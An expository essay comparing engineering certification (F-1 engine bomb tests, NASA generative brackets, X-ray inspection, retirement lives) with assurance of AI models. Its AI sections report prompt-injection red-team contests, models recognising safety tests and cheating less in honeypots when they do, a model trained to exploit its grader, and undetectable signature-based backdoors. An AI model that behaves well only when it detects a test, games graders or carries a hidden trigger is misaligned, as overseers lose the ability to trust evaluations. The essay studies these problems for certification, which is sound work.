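An invented test shows how a steady average can hide unstable answers. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. Whatever the wording, it gets 665 of them right and 65 wrong. On the other 270, each new wording is a coin toss. That makes 73 percent of the questions stable, the same share as in Hua and colleagues' experiment, and the expected score is 80 percent. Between one wording and another, chance moves the number of correct answers by about

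√(270 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 8

which is less than one percentage point. Anyone who looked only at the score would call the model steady, even though rewording can reverse the result on more than a quarter of the questions.

Growth in model size can work the same way. If thousands of small abilities each appear suddenly, but at different sizes, their average rises smoothly. A steel cable also stretches fairly smoothly under a growing load while its wires snap one at a time. Because the wires share the load, anyone using the cable can rely on their combined strength. People who use a language model have no such protection, since each of them depends on a particular answer. The smooth average is still useful for forecasting how many answers will be bad when someone is responsible for millions of them.

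### Two passes and the inputs between them

If a beam holds 50 kilonewtons and then 60, an engineer can conclude that it will hold 55. Passing two wordings of a question is weaker evidence about a third. In the invented test, 665 of the questions pass under any wording, and about 67 of the unstable ones pass twice by luck. Half of those 67 will fail under a third wording, so a question that has passed twice has about a 4.6 percent chance (34 in 732) of failing the third. That is lower than the 20 percent chance before any test, but no engineer would accept it for a load between two that a beam had already held. An attacker who can keep trying new wordings will eventually find a failure for nearly all of the 67, or about 9 percent of the questions that passed twice.

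Testers can learn more from the same questions by asking each one in many wordings and counting it as passed only if every answer is right. With 12 wordings, the hypothetical model's score would fall from 80 percent to about 66.5 percent, which is a better guide to what a user can depend on.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by a British safety consultancy for the UK's nuclear regulator, describes an AI model's output as "often a poorly behaved function of the inputs". This makes it hard to infer results between test cases, and the report considers testing alone very unlikely to give enough confidence. The National Academies likewise write that the safety of a learned component depends on assuming a form of smoothness, where an input between two training examples gets a response between theirs.

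That assumption is reasonable for some narrow systems. A network is most like a beam when its inputs are a few physical quantities with known ranges, its output is a number that ought to change gradually, and nobody can tamper with the sensors. The small networks that compress a collision-avoidance table nearly meet these conditions. Testers can compare the network's scores with every entry in the table, and a calculated limit on the slope can bound the scores between entries, although the final choice of manoeuvre can still flip when two scores are nearly equal. A network that estimates the distance to a runway from a camera image is harder to assure, because each change of light, weather or lens needs its own tests.

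## Stress tests, hostile tests and systems that recognise a test

When engineers can't predict what will trigger a failure, they can sometimes trigger it themselves and check that the machine recovers. Rocketdyne, a NASA contractor, did this in the 1960s with the F-1, the engine that lifted the Saturn V moon rocket. The method worked very well, partly because of conditions that language models don't meet.

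### Bombs in the F-1 engine

The failure engineers feared was combustion instability. A pressure wave can make the propellants burn faster where the pressure is high, and the faster burning strengthens the wave. In the F-1, such waves circled the combustion chamber roughly 500 times a second. In NASA's *Remembering the Giants* (2009), the Rocketdyne engineer Robert Biggs recalls eleven spontaneous instabilities that damaged engines, three of them beyond repair.

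Nobody could calculate which designs would be stable, so Rocketdyne relied heavily on trial and error. It tested 14 patterns of injector, the plate that sprays fuel and liquid oxygen into the chamber, and 15 arrangements of baffles, metal walls that divide the plate's face into compartments. Developing the F-1 took about 3,200 full-scale tests, about 2,000 of them in a stability programme that ran from October 1962 to September 1966. As late as 1993, Oefelein and Yang wrote in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* that data from full-scale engine tests were the most reliable guide to better designs.

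To rate a design, engineers ran the engine at full thrust and detonated 13.5 grains of powder (less than a gram) in the chamber. This roughly doubled the chamber pressure from its normal level of about 77 atmospheres. A Rocketdyne report from the end of 1964 gives a limit of 100 milliseconds for the resulting pressure waves to die out. The flight design had to recover within 45 milliseconds, enough time for a wave to travel around the chamber a little over 20 times.

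One of the intermediate designs ran for 11,040 seconds without a spontaneous instability, but it did not reliably recover from a bomb. Another unit of the same design took between 10 and 530 milliseconds to recover. Without the bomb tests, the clean running could not rule out a 4 percent chance of instability per engine per flight, by the 3/n rule and assuming a burn of about 150 seconds. At that rate, a rocket with five engines would have an instability on nearly one flight in five.

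The engineers then enlarged the fuel holes, which moved the flame away from the plate, and angled the nearest oxygen jets away from the baffles. In one series of tests, changing the angle cut the recovery time from about 60 milliseconds to under 13. The engineers had ideas about why these changes helped, but they made only moderate progress in explaining a fainter oscillation they called buzz. All 65 engines flown on 13 flights worked. Rocketdyne also ran the equivalent of 336 ground tests without a failure, having declared beforehand that each one would count.

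The bombs meant that engineers no longer had to know how often an instability would begin, or why. If the engine recovered from a pressure jump as large as its normal level, it would presumably recover from the smaller disturbances that occur by chance. They could reason this way because they knew from earlier failures what to provoke, and because pressure gauges recorded both the size of the shock and the speed of the recovery. The engine's response was also purely physical, so it could not recognise a test and behave better during it.

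The bombs gave no information about other kinds of failure. Blades in the oxygen pump broke four times and destroyed four engines, and Biggs says two exhaustive investigations could not explain why all four failures happened at around 110 seconds.

### Red-teaming

AI developers also try to provoke failures through red-teaming, in which people or other models search for inputs that make a system behave harmfully. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. They used indirect prompt injection, placing instructions in material that an agent would read, such as a web page. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submitted attacks and 8,648 successes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 people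 made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

Each successful attack is solid evidence that a failure exists, but it is harder to get a failure rate from the totals. Attackers in the 2026 contest succeeded in 3.2 percent of chats and with 12.8 percent of submissions. Neither figure predicts how often an agent will go wrong in use, because most web pages contain no attack, while a determined attacker may try thousands of times. In the 2025 contest, a single query produced violations for 20 to 60 percent of the targeted behaviours, and ten queries did so for nearly all of them on most models.

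A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. Suppose a team attacks a model for 200 hours without success. If its success rate is constant, the 3/n rule puts an upper limit on that rate of about one success per 67 hours. A similar team with 2,000 hours could still succeed up to 30 times, and a more skilled one might do better. The failed search therefore limits what similar people would find with the same effort.

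Passing a red-team search doesn't put an upper limit on how often a model will fail in ordinary use. A model with a secret trigger phrase, like the poisoned ones described earlier, could pass because nobody guessed the phrase. A model that gives dangerous medical advice once in 1,000 ordinary questions could pass because the attackers were looking for something else. Red-teamers also have no equivalent of the pressure gauge, so they can't tell whether their attacks were stronger than those the model will face after release.

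Developers come closer to the bomb test when they start from a failure they have already seen. After several incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built hostile tests from the observed failures. The company found that improving results on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. As with the F-1, the testers knew which failure to provoke and could check afterwards whether passing the test had helped.

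### Volkswagen's emissions software

The F-1 had no way to detect a test, but Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The signals that the software used to recognise a test included the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA's legal notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. An official test has to follow a fixed procedure so that regulators can compare cars, but this also made the test easy to recognise.

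Regulators' routine checks of cars already in use had not revealed the problem. It came to light because the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions. The group chose cars sold in America as its examples. West Virginia University's engine research centre, CAFEE, tested three cars in the laboratory and on the road between March and May 2013, according to its timeline (CAFEE, 2019). For the road tests, the researchers carried a scaled-down version of the laboratory's instruments in the car, powered by a small generator or battery pack (West Virginia University, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). This let them measure exhaust without the signals that identified a test.

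The researchers submitted their final report in May 2014. Volkswagen's engineers admitted the software's existence to California's regulator on September 3, 2015, more than two years after the measurements, and EPA issued its notice 15 days later.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but a language model can start behaving differently in tests without anyone intending it. Its training text may include descriptions of safety tests, and developers often train it further on artificial tasks that resemble those tests.

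### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The simplest way to look for it is to read the model's written reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises several such results from 2025. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs where it schemed. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic reported that the rate of such reasoning rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These are minimum figures, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

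Li and colleagues measured this ability directly by asking 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

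The comparison with real transcripts is essential, because a model that calls everything a test would seem very good at recognising tests if it were shown only tests. In one of the team's experiments, models mistook real coding sessions for tests 41 percent of the time when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, and 60 percent of the time when a Gemini model had.

A model that distinguishes tests from real conversations with an AUROC of 0.89 makes many mistakes, but it could still be hard to catch if it used this ability to decide when to misbehave. Suppose its scores for tests and for real conversations form two bell curves of equal width, with averages 1.73 standard deviations apart. If it misbehaved in the two thirds of real conversations that looked most real to it, it would also misbehave in about one test in ten, and testers would soon notice. A more cautious model might misbehave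 only in conversations that looked more real than all but one test in 1,000. That would still include about 9 percent of real conversations, and testers running 1,000 tests would catch it only once on average. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

Other researchers look for awareness inside the network. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple weighted sum of internal values could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. Anthropic also looks for cases where awareness influences a model's choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports signs of this influence in 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated audits, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5,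 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

These percentages measure different things, so the fall from 80 percent for Sonnet 4.5 to 43 percent for Mythos 5.2 is not evidence of progress. Newer models generally show more awareness when compared using the same method.

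### What recognition does to behaviour

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what the models did.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared tests with similar situations in actual use, on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. Unexpectedly, all six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was for. In a follow-up experiment, telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct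 purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

A small experiment with a newer model looks more like the Volkswagen case. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a test with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than Claude Opus 5.5 across a set of honeypots, but seemed to exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 on other kinds of task. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The finding may fit OpenAI's result, because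 the added line said what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark.

Longterm Wiki, a reference site, summarises an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 related to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested in 0 to 40 percent of cases instead of 80 percent, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to between 1 and 9 percent. This suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Training meant to improve safety can also increase this recognition. When researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to scheme, it schemed less, but it mentioned being tested in 4.5 percent of cases, up from 2.3 percent.

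Tests of ability can also become unreliable when a system recognises them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) found that the model identified a web-search test and obtained its answers.

Awareness of being tested can make a model look better or worse, so a certifier can't simply mark its results down by a standard amount. The system card for Mythos 5.2 doesn't settle how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of either. Even a rough estimate would help. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but recognises 800 of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 200 are informative, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 1.5 percent instead of 0.3 percent. The 1.5 percent figure also assumes that those 200 tests are typical of real use.

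### Tests that are harder to recognise

The most direct remedy is to remove the cues. Petri 2.0, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, includes a program that checks whether scenarios are realistic. Longterm Wiki reports that this reduced models' awareness of being tested by 47.3 percent, which leaves about half of it in place. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests that developers also keep descriptions of particular tests out of the text they train on. So far, the proposal is supported by argument but not by experiments. Combining it with public scrutiny would also take some care, since outsiders can judge a test only if someone tells them how it works.

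Developers can also take their tests from real use, which is the closest equivalent to driving a car fitted with instruments. When OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with a new model, Williams and colleagues found that the model showed signs of knowing it was being tested about as often as in actual use, unlike in traditional tests. But Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced up to nine of the last messages in a conversation, traces of the model that wrote the original still affected how much the conversation looked like a test. Past conversations also rarely contain the dangerous situations that red-teamers construct, so developers probably can't use them to learn how an agent would act with access to a power station's controls.

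When a model can recognise a test, researchers can still build the artificial situation and then reduce the model's awareness that it is artificial. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment by Tim Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Because they had trained the difference into the model themselves, they knew which behaviour the adjustment should produce. With an ordinary model, a certifier would have to judge whether the adjustment had revealed the model's normal behaviour or had changed something else.

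The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often don't have. According to Longterm Wiki, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was so aware of being tested that the firm could not properly assess its alignment.

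## Inspection and analysis of the finished product

A model may behave differently when it detects a test, but inspecting its weights does not change them. Inspection is therefore attractive when test results are in doubt, but it helps only if the inspector can predict an object's behaviour from its internal structure. Engineers can do this for metal parts, including parts whose shapes nobody can explain.

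### How engineers analyse an unexplained shape

Ryan McClelland, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, designs brackets and mounts with commercial optimization software. He calls them evolved structures, and many resemble bones. He told NASA that they look "somewhat alien and weird" but make sense "once you see them in function".

McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* explains the method. The engineer marks where metal must be, such as around bolt holes, and where it must not be, such as in the path of a telescope's light. The engineer also enters the loads and a target weight. The software fills the free space with small cubes of simulated metal and calculates the stress in them. It then removes material where the stress is low and repeats the process, leaving struts that nobody drew.

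The stress calculation is called finite element analysis. The software divides the part into small pieces, or elements, that are simple enough for known equations. A short bar of length L and cross-section A, in a metal of stiffness E, stretches by a distance u under the force

F = (EA/L) × u

A solid element has more corners and can deform in more directions, but for small movements a table of numbers still relates the movement of its corners to the forces on them. Neighbouring elements share corners, so the software can add all the tables into one large table K and solve

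K × u = F

where u now lists the movement of every corner and F every load. The stresses follow from the movements. Combined with the masses, the same table gives the frequencies at which the part will vibrate. The equations for one element come from the theory of elasticity, which applies to a strange shape as well as to a plain one.

Engineers check that the elements are small enough by shrinking them until the answer changes by less than, say, 5 percent. The optimizer's cubes are too coarse to show narrow peaks of stress near the bolts, so the guide requires a separate, detailed analysis before anyone makes the part. The engineer then calculates a margin of safety, which has to be positive:

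margin = allowable stress / (safety factor × calculated stress) − 1

This still takes judgement. In one of the guide's examples, the software calculated 232.5 megapascals (MPa) at the edge of a bolt hole and 83 MPa one element away. The peak appeared because the model treated the bolted surface as perfectly rigid, which no real joint is, so McClelland uses the 83 MPa figure. If the metal's allowable stress were 240 MPa and the safety factor 1.25, the margin would be +1.31 with the lower figure and −0.17 with the higher one. To justify ignoring the peak, an engineer needs to know what caused it.

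### The EXCITE bracket

McClelland (2022), in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, follows one part from its requirements to its tests. The bracket holds a 1.35 kg assembly that redirects light inside EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope for studying planets around other stars. It had to survive the jolt of a parachute opening, which NASA set at up to ten times the force of gravity. Its lowest natural frequency had to exceed 100 Hz, so that the telescope's cooler would not set it vibrating. If the bracket is treated as a spring with a weight on the end, that means a stiffness of at least

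1.35 × (2π × 100)² ≈ 530,000 newtons per metre

or about the weight of a 54 kg person to bend it by one millimetre. The target mass was 0.2 kg.

Two expert engineers spent two days producing four designs. Only one met the requirements, and it would have been hard to manufacture. The software method took half an hour of one engineer's time and about an hour of computing. Its design for milling reached 740 Hz per kilogram, compared with 240 for the third human design, and had about a seventh of that design's peak stress. These results come from a single comparison, reported by the man who developed the software method.

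The physical tests are better evidence for a certifier. Goddard ordered four versions, two milled and two 3D-printed, and shook three of them. Their lowest natural frequencies were all within 3 percent of the predictions. The brackets that engineers loaded to failure generally held more than three times the predicted load, probably because the analysis had based strength on the single most stressed point. The milled bracket was stronger than the printed ones, contrary to the prediction. McClelland suspects that the suppliers' data on the printed metals were less accurate. So the analysis worked well on the odd shape, and its errors came from sources that would also affect an ordinary bracket.

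McClelland reports similar vibration results for other parts. NASA's *Generative Design* quotes his warning that the software needs "a human eye" because it sometimes makes structures too thin. In 2024, McClelland's *Evolved Structures* listed planned uses on the Dragonfly mission to Saturn's moon Titan and on Mars Sample Return. By May 2026 he was speaking about full payload designs, according to NASA's *AI/ML STIG Seminar* (2026).

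### Flaws inside the metal

Finite element analysis applies to the drawing, so inspectors have to check that the metal matches it. They measure the position and size of each strut, mainly to catch gross errors such as a part made from the wrong file. A printed part can also contain hidden voids, which inspectors look for with X-ray computed tomography (CT). A computer combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional map of small cubes called voxels.

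Whether an X-ray CT scan reveals a void depends on the void's shape as well as its size. In *Non-destructive detection of critical defects in additive manufacturing*, Baig, Jam and colleagues scanned the same piece of printed aluminium at several resolutions and used the sharpest scan as the reference. With voxels of about 11 micrometres and a sample 10 mm thick, the scan showed a nearly round void measuring 38 micrometres but missed a jagged one measuring 95, because its thin branches were lost in the noise. In *Efficacy of X-ray Computed Tomography for Flaw Detection*, Reutzel, Nassar and colleagues found that such scans can reveal fewer than 5 percent of flaws even with 10-micrometre voxels. Results also vary between laboratories. NASA's *Optimization of X-Ray CT Measurement Accuracy for Metal AM Components* cites a comparison of ten facilities in which the largest measured pore varied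 by a factor of 4.5 and the estimated total porosity by a factor of more than 7.

These figures make CT usable as evidence, even though they make it look poor, because an engineer who knows what an inspection misses can allow for it. The usual aerospace standard is 95 percent confidence that the inspection detects at least 90 percent of flaws of a stated size. An inspector can show this by finding all of 29 known flaws, by the same arithmetic as for a B-basis strength value.

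Some printed parts have regions that no scan can cover reliably. *Agency Additive Manufacturing (AM) Certification Support Team (AACT) Risk Reduction* (Park, Tilson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for NASA to judge such parts when a crack could be catastrophic. Engineers first calculate the smallest starting flaw that could grow to failure in service. If inspectors can reliably detect flaws of that size, inspection protects the part. If they can't, but the printing process normally produces only smaller flaws, safety depends on preventing mistakes in the process. If the process normally produces flaws that large, the part is at risk even when the process runs as planned. When inspection can't reliably detect the critical flaw, engineers have to rely on process control to establish which flaws might be there.

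### Formal verification of neural networks

An inspector can read every parameter of a neural network exactly, so the hard part is analysis. The closest equivalent to finite element analysis is formal verification, which means proving that no input in a stated set can produce a forbidden output.

The best-known early example is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which studied a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. The prototype used 45 small networks, each with 300 units that output either the total of their inputs or zero. Each network used the speeds and courses of the two aircraft to advise either that the way was clear or that the drone should turn.

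Three hundred units have 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 10^90, so nobody can check them one by one. A small example shows how a program can avoid checking most of them. Suppose a network has two units and its input x is between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, the other does the same for −x, and the network adds the two. To prove that the sum never exceeds 1, a program might first calculate that each unit outputs at most 1, but this only limits the sum to 2. It then splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive, the second unit is off and the sum is x. Otherwise, the first unit is off and the sum is −x, and in both cases the sum is at most 1. In a larger network, rough limits are often enough, and the program splits only the units that still affect the answer.

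Katz and colleagues' program worked similarly. It used a standard method for solving linear constraints to search for a counterexample, allowed units to break their on-off rule temporarily, and split a unit into two cases only when repairs kept failing. If every case led to a contradiction, no counterexample existed. The team proved, for instance, that the networks always report that the way is clear when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. Each proof covers a whole region of inputs, which no number of passed tests could do. But it assumes that the sensor readings are right, and it covers only the properties somebody wrote down. The problem is also NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

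Verification programs now compete every year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams entered in July 2026, and they still call network verification an open problem. The test cases still include the ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 weights each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million.

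The properties are much weaker, so the advance is smaller than the ten-thousandfold it appears to be. For an image classifier, a typical proof, like the certificates for altered pictures described earlier, covers small changes to one particular picture, which is far less than covering every aircraft on a collision course. The organisers limit each set of problems to six hours on one rented computer, so a certifier with more time could prove somewhat more.

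Many verification methods treat arithmetic as exact, but real computers round, so the competition's organisers had to write a special rule for counterexamples that hold only to within 0.0001. Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, so a program that errs once in 16 answers scores zero overall. A certifier would need a program that errs far less often, or a separate check of each proof.

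Besides a language model's size, another obstacle is that the tools can only check a property written as a set of conditions on numbers. The competition's new format can express more than the old one, including comparisons between two runs of a network, such as the rule that raising a sensor reading never lowers the output. But nobody knows how to write "gives no dangerous medical advice" as conditions on numbers.

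### What interpretability methods find

Interpretability research tries to explain what a network's internal values represent and how they produce its output. One method for image classifiers is a heatmap of the pixels that contributed most to the answer. *Certifiable AI* (Landgrebe, 2022) describes a case in which heatmaps revealed that a network recognised horses by a note printed on the photographs. When researchers put the note on pictures of cars, the network labelled them horses. Ordinary tests would have missed this fault, as with the network that recognised bears by the snow.

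Researchers often train a second, simpler network to rewrite a language model's internal values as a combination of a few items, called features, from a long list. They then name each feature after the texts that activate it most. A name is a hypothesis, and researchers can test it by suppressing the feature, as Anthropic did with the features for suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rewriting is never exact, so the list misses some of what the model does.

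Few studies report how often such methods find a known fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting errors in the program that graded its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, and the one that could only converse with the model did not. The successful teams also searched the data and tried clever prompts, so the result doesn't measure the detection rate of interpretability alone. By the formula for a clean record, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent, and all three teams studied the same model.

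Later that year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had an AI agent play the same game many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, they report that it succeeded in at most 13 percent of single investigations under realistic conditions, and in 42 percent when another program pooled the findings of many. These rates are well below the 90 percent that aerospace inspectors aim for, but a certifier can use them to judge how little to conclude from a single investigation that finds nothing.

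### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Better tools would presumably find more, but inspection has a theoretical limit. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give an attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection will detect.

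Their first construction uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. The altered network treats some fine details of the input as a message and others as its signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the same answer as the original. A tester who sees only the answers would have to forge a signature to notice any difference, so running more tests would not help.

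Someone who read the network's code could still spot the signature check. The second construction prevents this for a simpler kind of learning, in which the first layer is fixed random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after. The attacker draws those numbers from a rigged distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from an ordinary one. The backdoor then stays hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and all the training data, and even if the attacker must use a prescribed training method and data.

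The proofs assume that the trainer intends to deceive and that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer, an assumption much of internet security also relies on. They do not show that accidental faults are equally well hidden, and the second construction doesn't cover large networks trained in the usual way. Within those limits, even a perfect scan and unlimited honest effort would not clear a network from an untrusted supplier. A certifier would have to control the training process, for example by choosing the random numbers and repeating the training.

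A user can sometimes disarm a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for tasks where the right answers follow a known kind of mathematical pattern. For example, suppose the right answer f(x) is a simple weighted sum of the inputs. Then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The user can pick r at random, run the network on x + r and on r, and subtract the second output from the first. The network never receives x itself, so a secret signal in x has no effect. The method does not work for tasks such as writing an essay, which have no known mathematical structure.

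### Whether a certifier needs an explanation

People who disagree about the need for explanation often have different failure rates in mind. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider critical systems, which typically must fail less than once in a billion demands. They argue that tests alone are enough only for everyday risks, and that any further confidence has to come from near-complete understanding of the design. Since they consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, they would trust the network as little as possible and rely on guards.

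The F-1 engine does not contradict them, even though it flew before anyone could fully explain its instability. Its clean record of about 400 engine runs shows only that the failure rate was probably below about 1 in 130, which was good enough for a moon rocket but would be far too high for an airliner.

Alex London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors should care more about accuracy than about explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled them. In a large American trial that began in the 1980s, drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats as intended but increased deaths.

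London is right about the risks that a trial can measure. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, its rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A risk that small can be acceptable when the untreated disease is worse and a doctor can stop the treatment. The same reasoning supports using an unexplained network to help read scans, if a trial shows that patients do better with it. It doesn't extend to a required failure rate of one in a billion, which is too low for a trial to measure.

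Landgrebe goes further and holds that nobody can explain deep networks at all. He requires an explanation to be a causal account as exact as Maxwell's equations, and no person could grasp one with billions of terms. He considers heatmaps and similar methods subjective interpretations that do not improve predictions about particular cases. His own horse example counts against that last claim, because a partial account correctly predicted what the network would do with a car.

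He proposes certification instead of explanation for systems that combine learning with formal logic and ontologies, which are explicit descriptions of the things in a field and how they relate. Engineers would specify, build and test each system for a technical use. Certification replaces explanation only in part, since people understand the logical components. The approach suits jobs whose rules someone can write down. How low a failure rate it can support depends on whether the logic catches the learned component's mistakes.

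AI researchers disagree about how reliable interpretability can become. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to a brain scan and wrote that his company aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. A month later, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that neither interpretability nor any other current approach was likely to give high confidence about very capable systems. He still wanted to use interpretability as one of several layers of protection.

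The two forecasts are closer than the titles suggest, because finding most problems is a much lower standard than certifying that none remain. Suppose one model in 100 has a dangerous hidden aim, and an inspection finds 90 percent of these without raising false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having such an aim, an improvement well worth the effort. To reduce that chance to one in a billion by inspection alone, inspectors could miss no more than one dangerous model in 10 million. To demonstrate that miss rate, they would have to find about 30 million planted examples without missing any.

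## Operating limits and independent safeguards

Neither tests nor inspection can show that a large network will fail less than once in a billion demands. Without such evidence, engineers can forbid some uses so that the evidence they do have only needs to cover the rest. They can also add a guard that takes over when the product is about to do something dangerous. Aviation has long used both methods, and both need a reliable measurement to trigger them.

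### Flight envelopes and retirement lives

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads within which its makers have shown it flies safely. For example, most airliners are built for manoeuvres of up to 2.5 g, in which the wings lift two and a half times the aircraft's weight. If pilots stay within that limit, the makers don't need evidence of how the aircraft behaves in a 4 g turn. Pilots can read their speed and height from instruments, and on Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners the flight computers normally keep the aircraft from exceeding 2.5 g, however hard the pilot pulls.

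Such protection depends on the sensors. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers dropped their protection against stalling. The crew stalled the aircraft without realising it, and all 228 people on board died.

Engineers also limit how long some parts stay in service, because repeated loading slowly cracks metal. They test a part until it fails, divide its life by a scatter factor, and retire the parts in service at the resulting age, even if they look perfect. Suppose a landing-gear fitting cracks after 90,000 simulated flights. Another fitting of the same design might crack much sooner. Engineers usually describe this variation on a logarithmic scale, and earlier tests of the metal might give a standard deviation of 0.15 in the base-10 logarithm of the life. The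 tested fitting may itself have been unusually good, so the difference between its logarithm and another fitting's has a larger standard deviation, 0.15 × √2, or about 0.21. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the second fitting falls more than 3.09 of these standard deviations below the first. The scatter factor for that level of risk is

10^(3.09 × 0.21) ≈ 4.5

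and the retirement life is 90,000 / 4.5 = 20,000 flights, or about 14 years at four flights a day.

The limit works only if the airline counts the flights, so a life-limited part with missing records can't stay in service. The count also has to reflect how heavily each flight loads the part. If a metal's life falls with the fifth power of the stress, flights that load the part 10 percent harder use up its life 1.6 times as fast. Air forces therefore fit many combat aircraft with instruments that record the loads.

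A network's weights don't wear out, but test results become less relevant as the mix of inputs changes. The closest counterpart to a retirement life would be an expiry date on the approval, but nobody has the data to calculate a scatter factor for setting that date.

### Operational design domains

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the counterpart of an aircraft's flight envelope. According to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, the domain can include a geographic area, types of road and a range of speeds. Regulators use it to decide where the vehicle may go.

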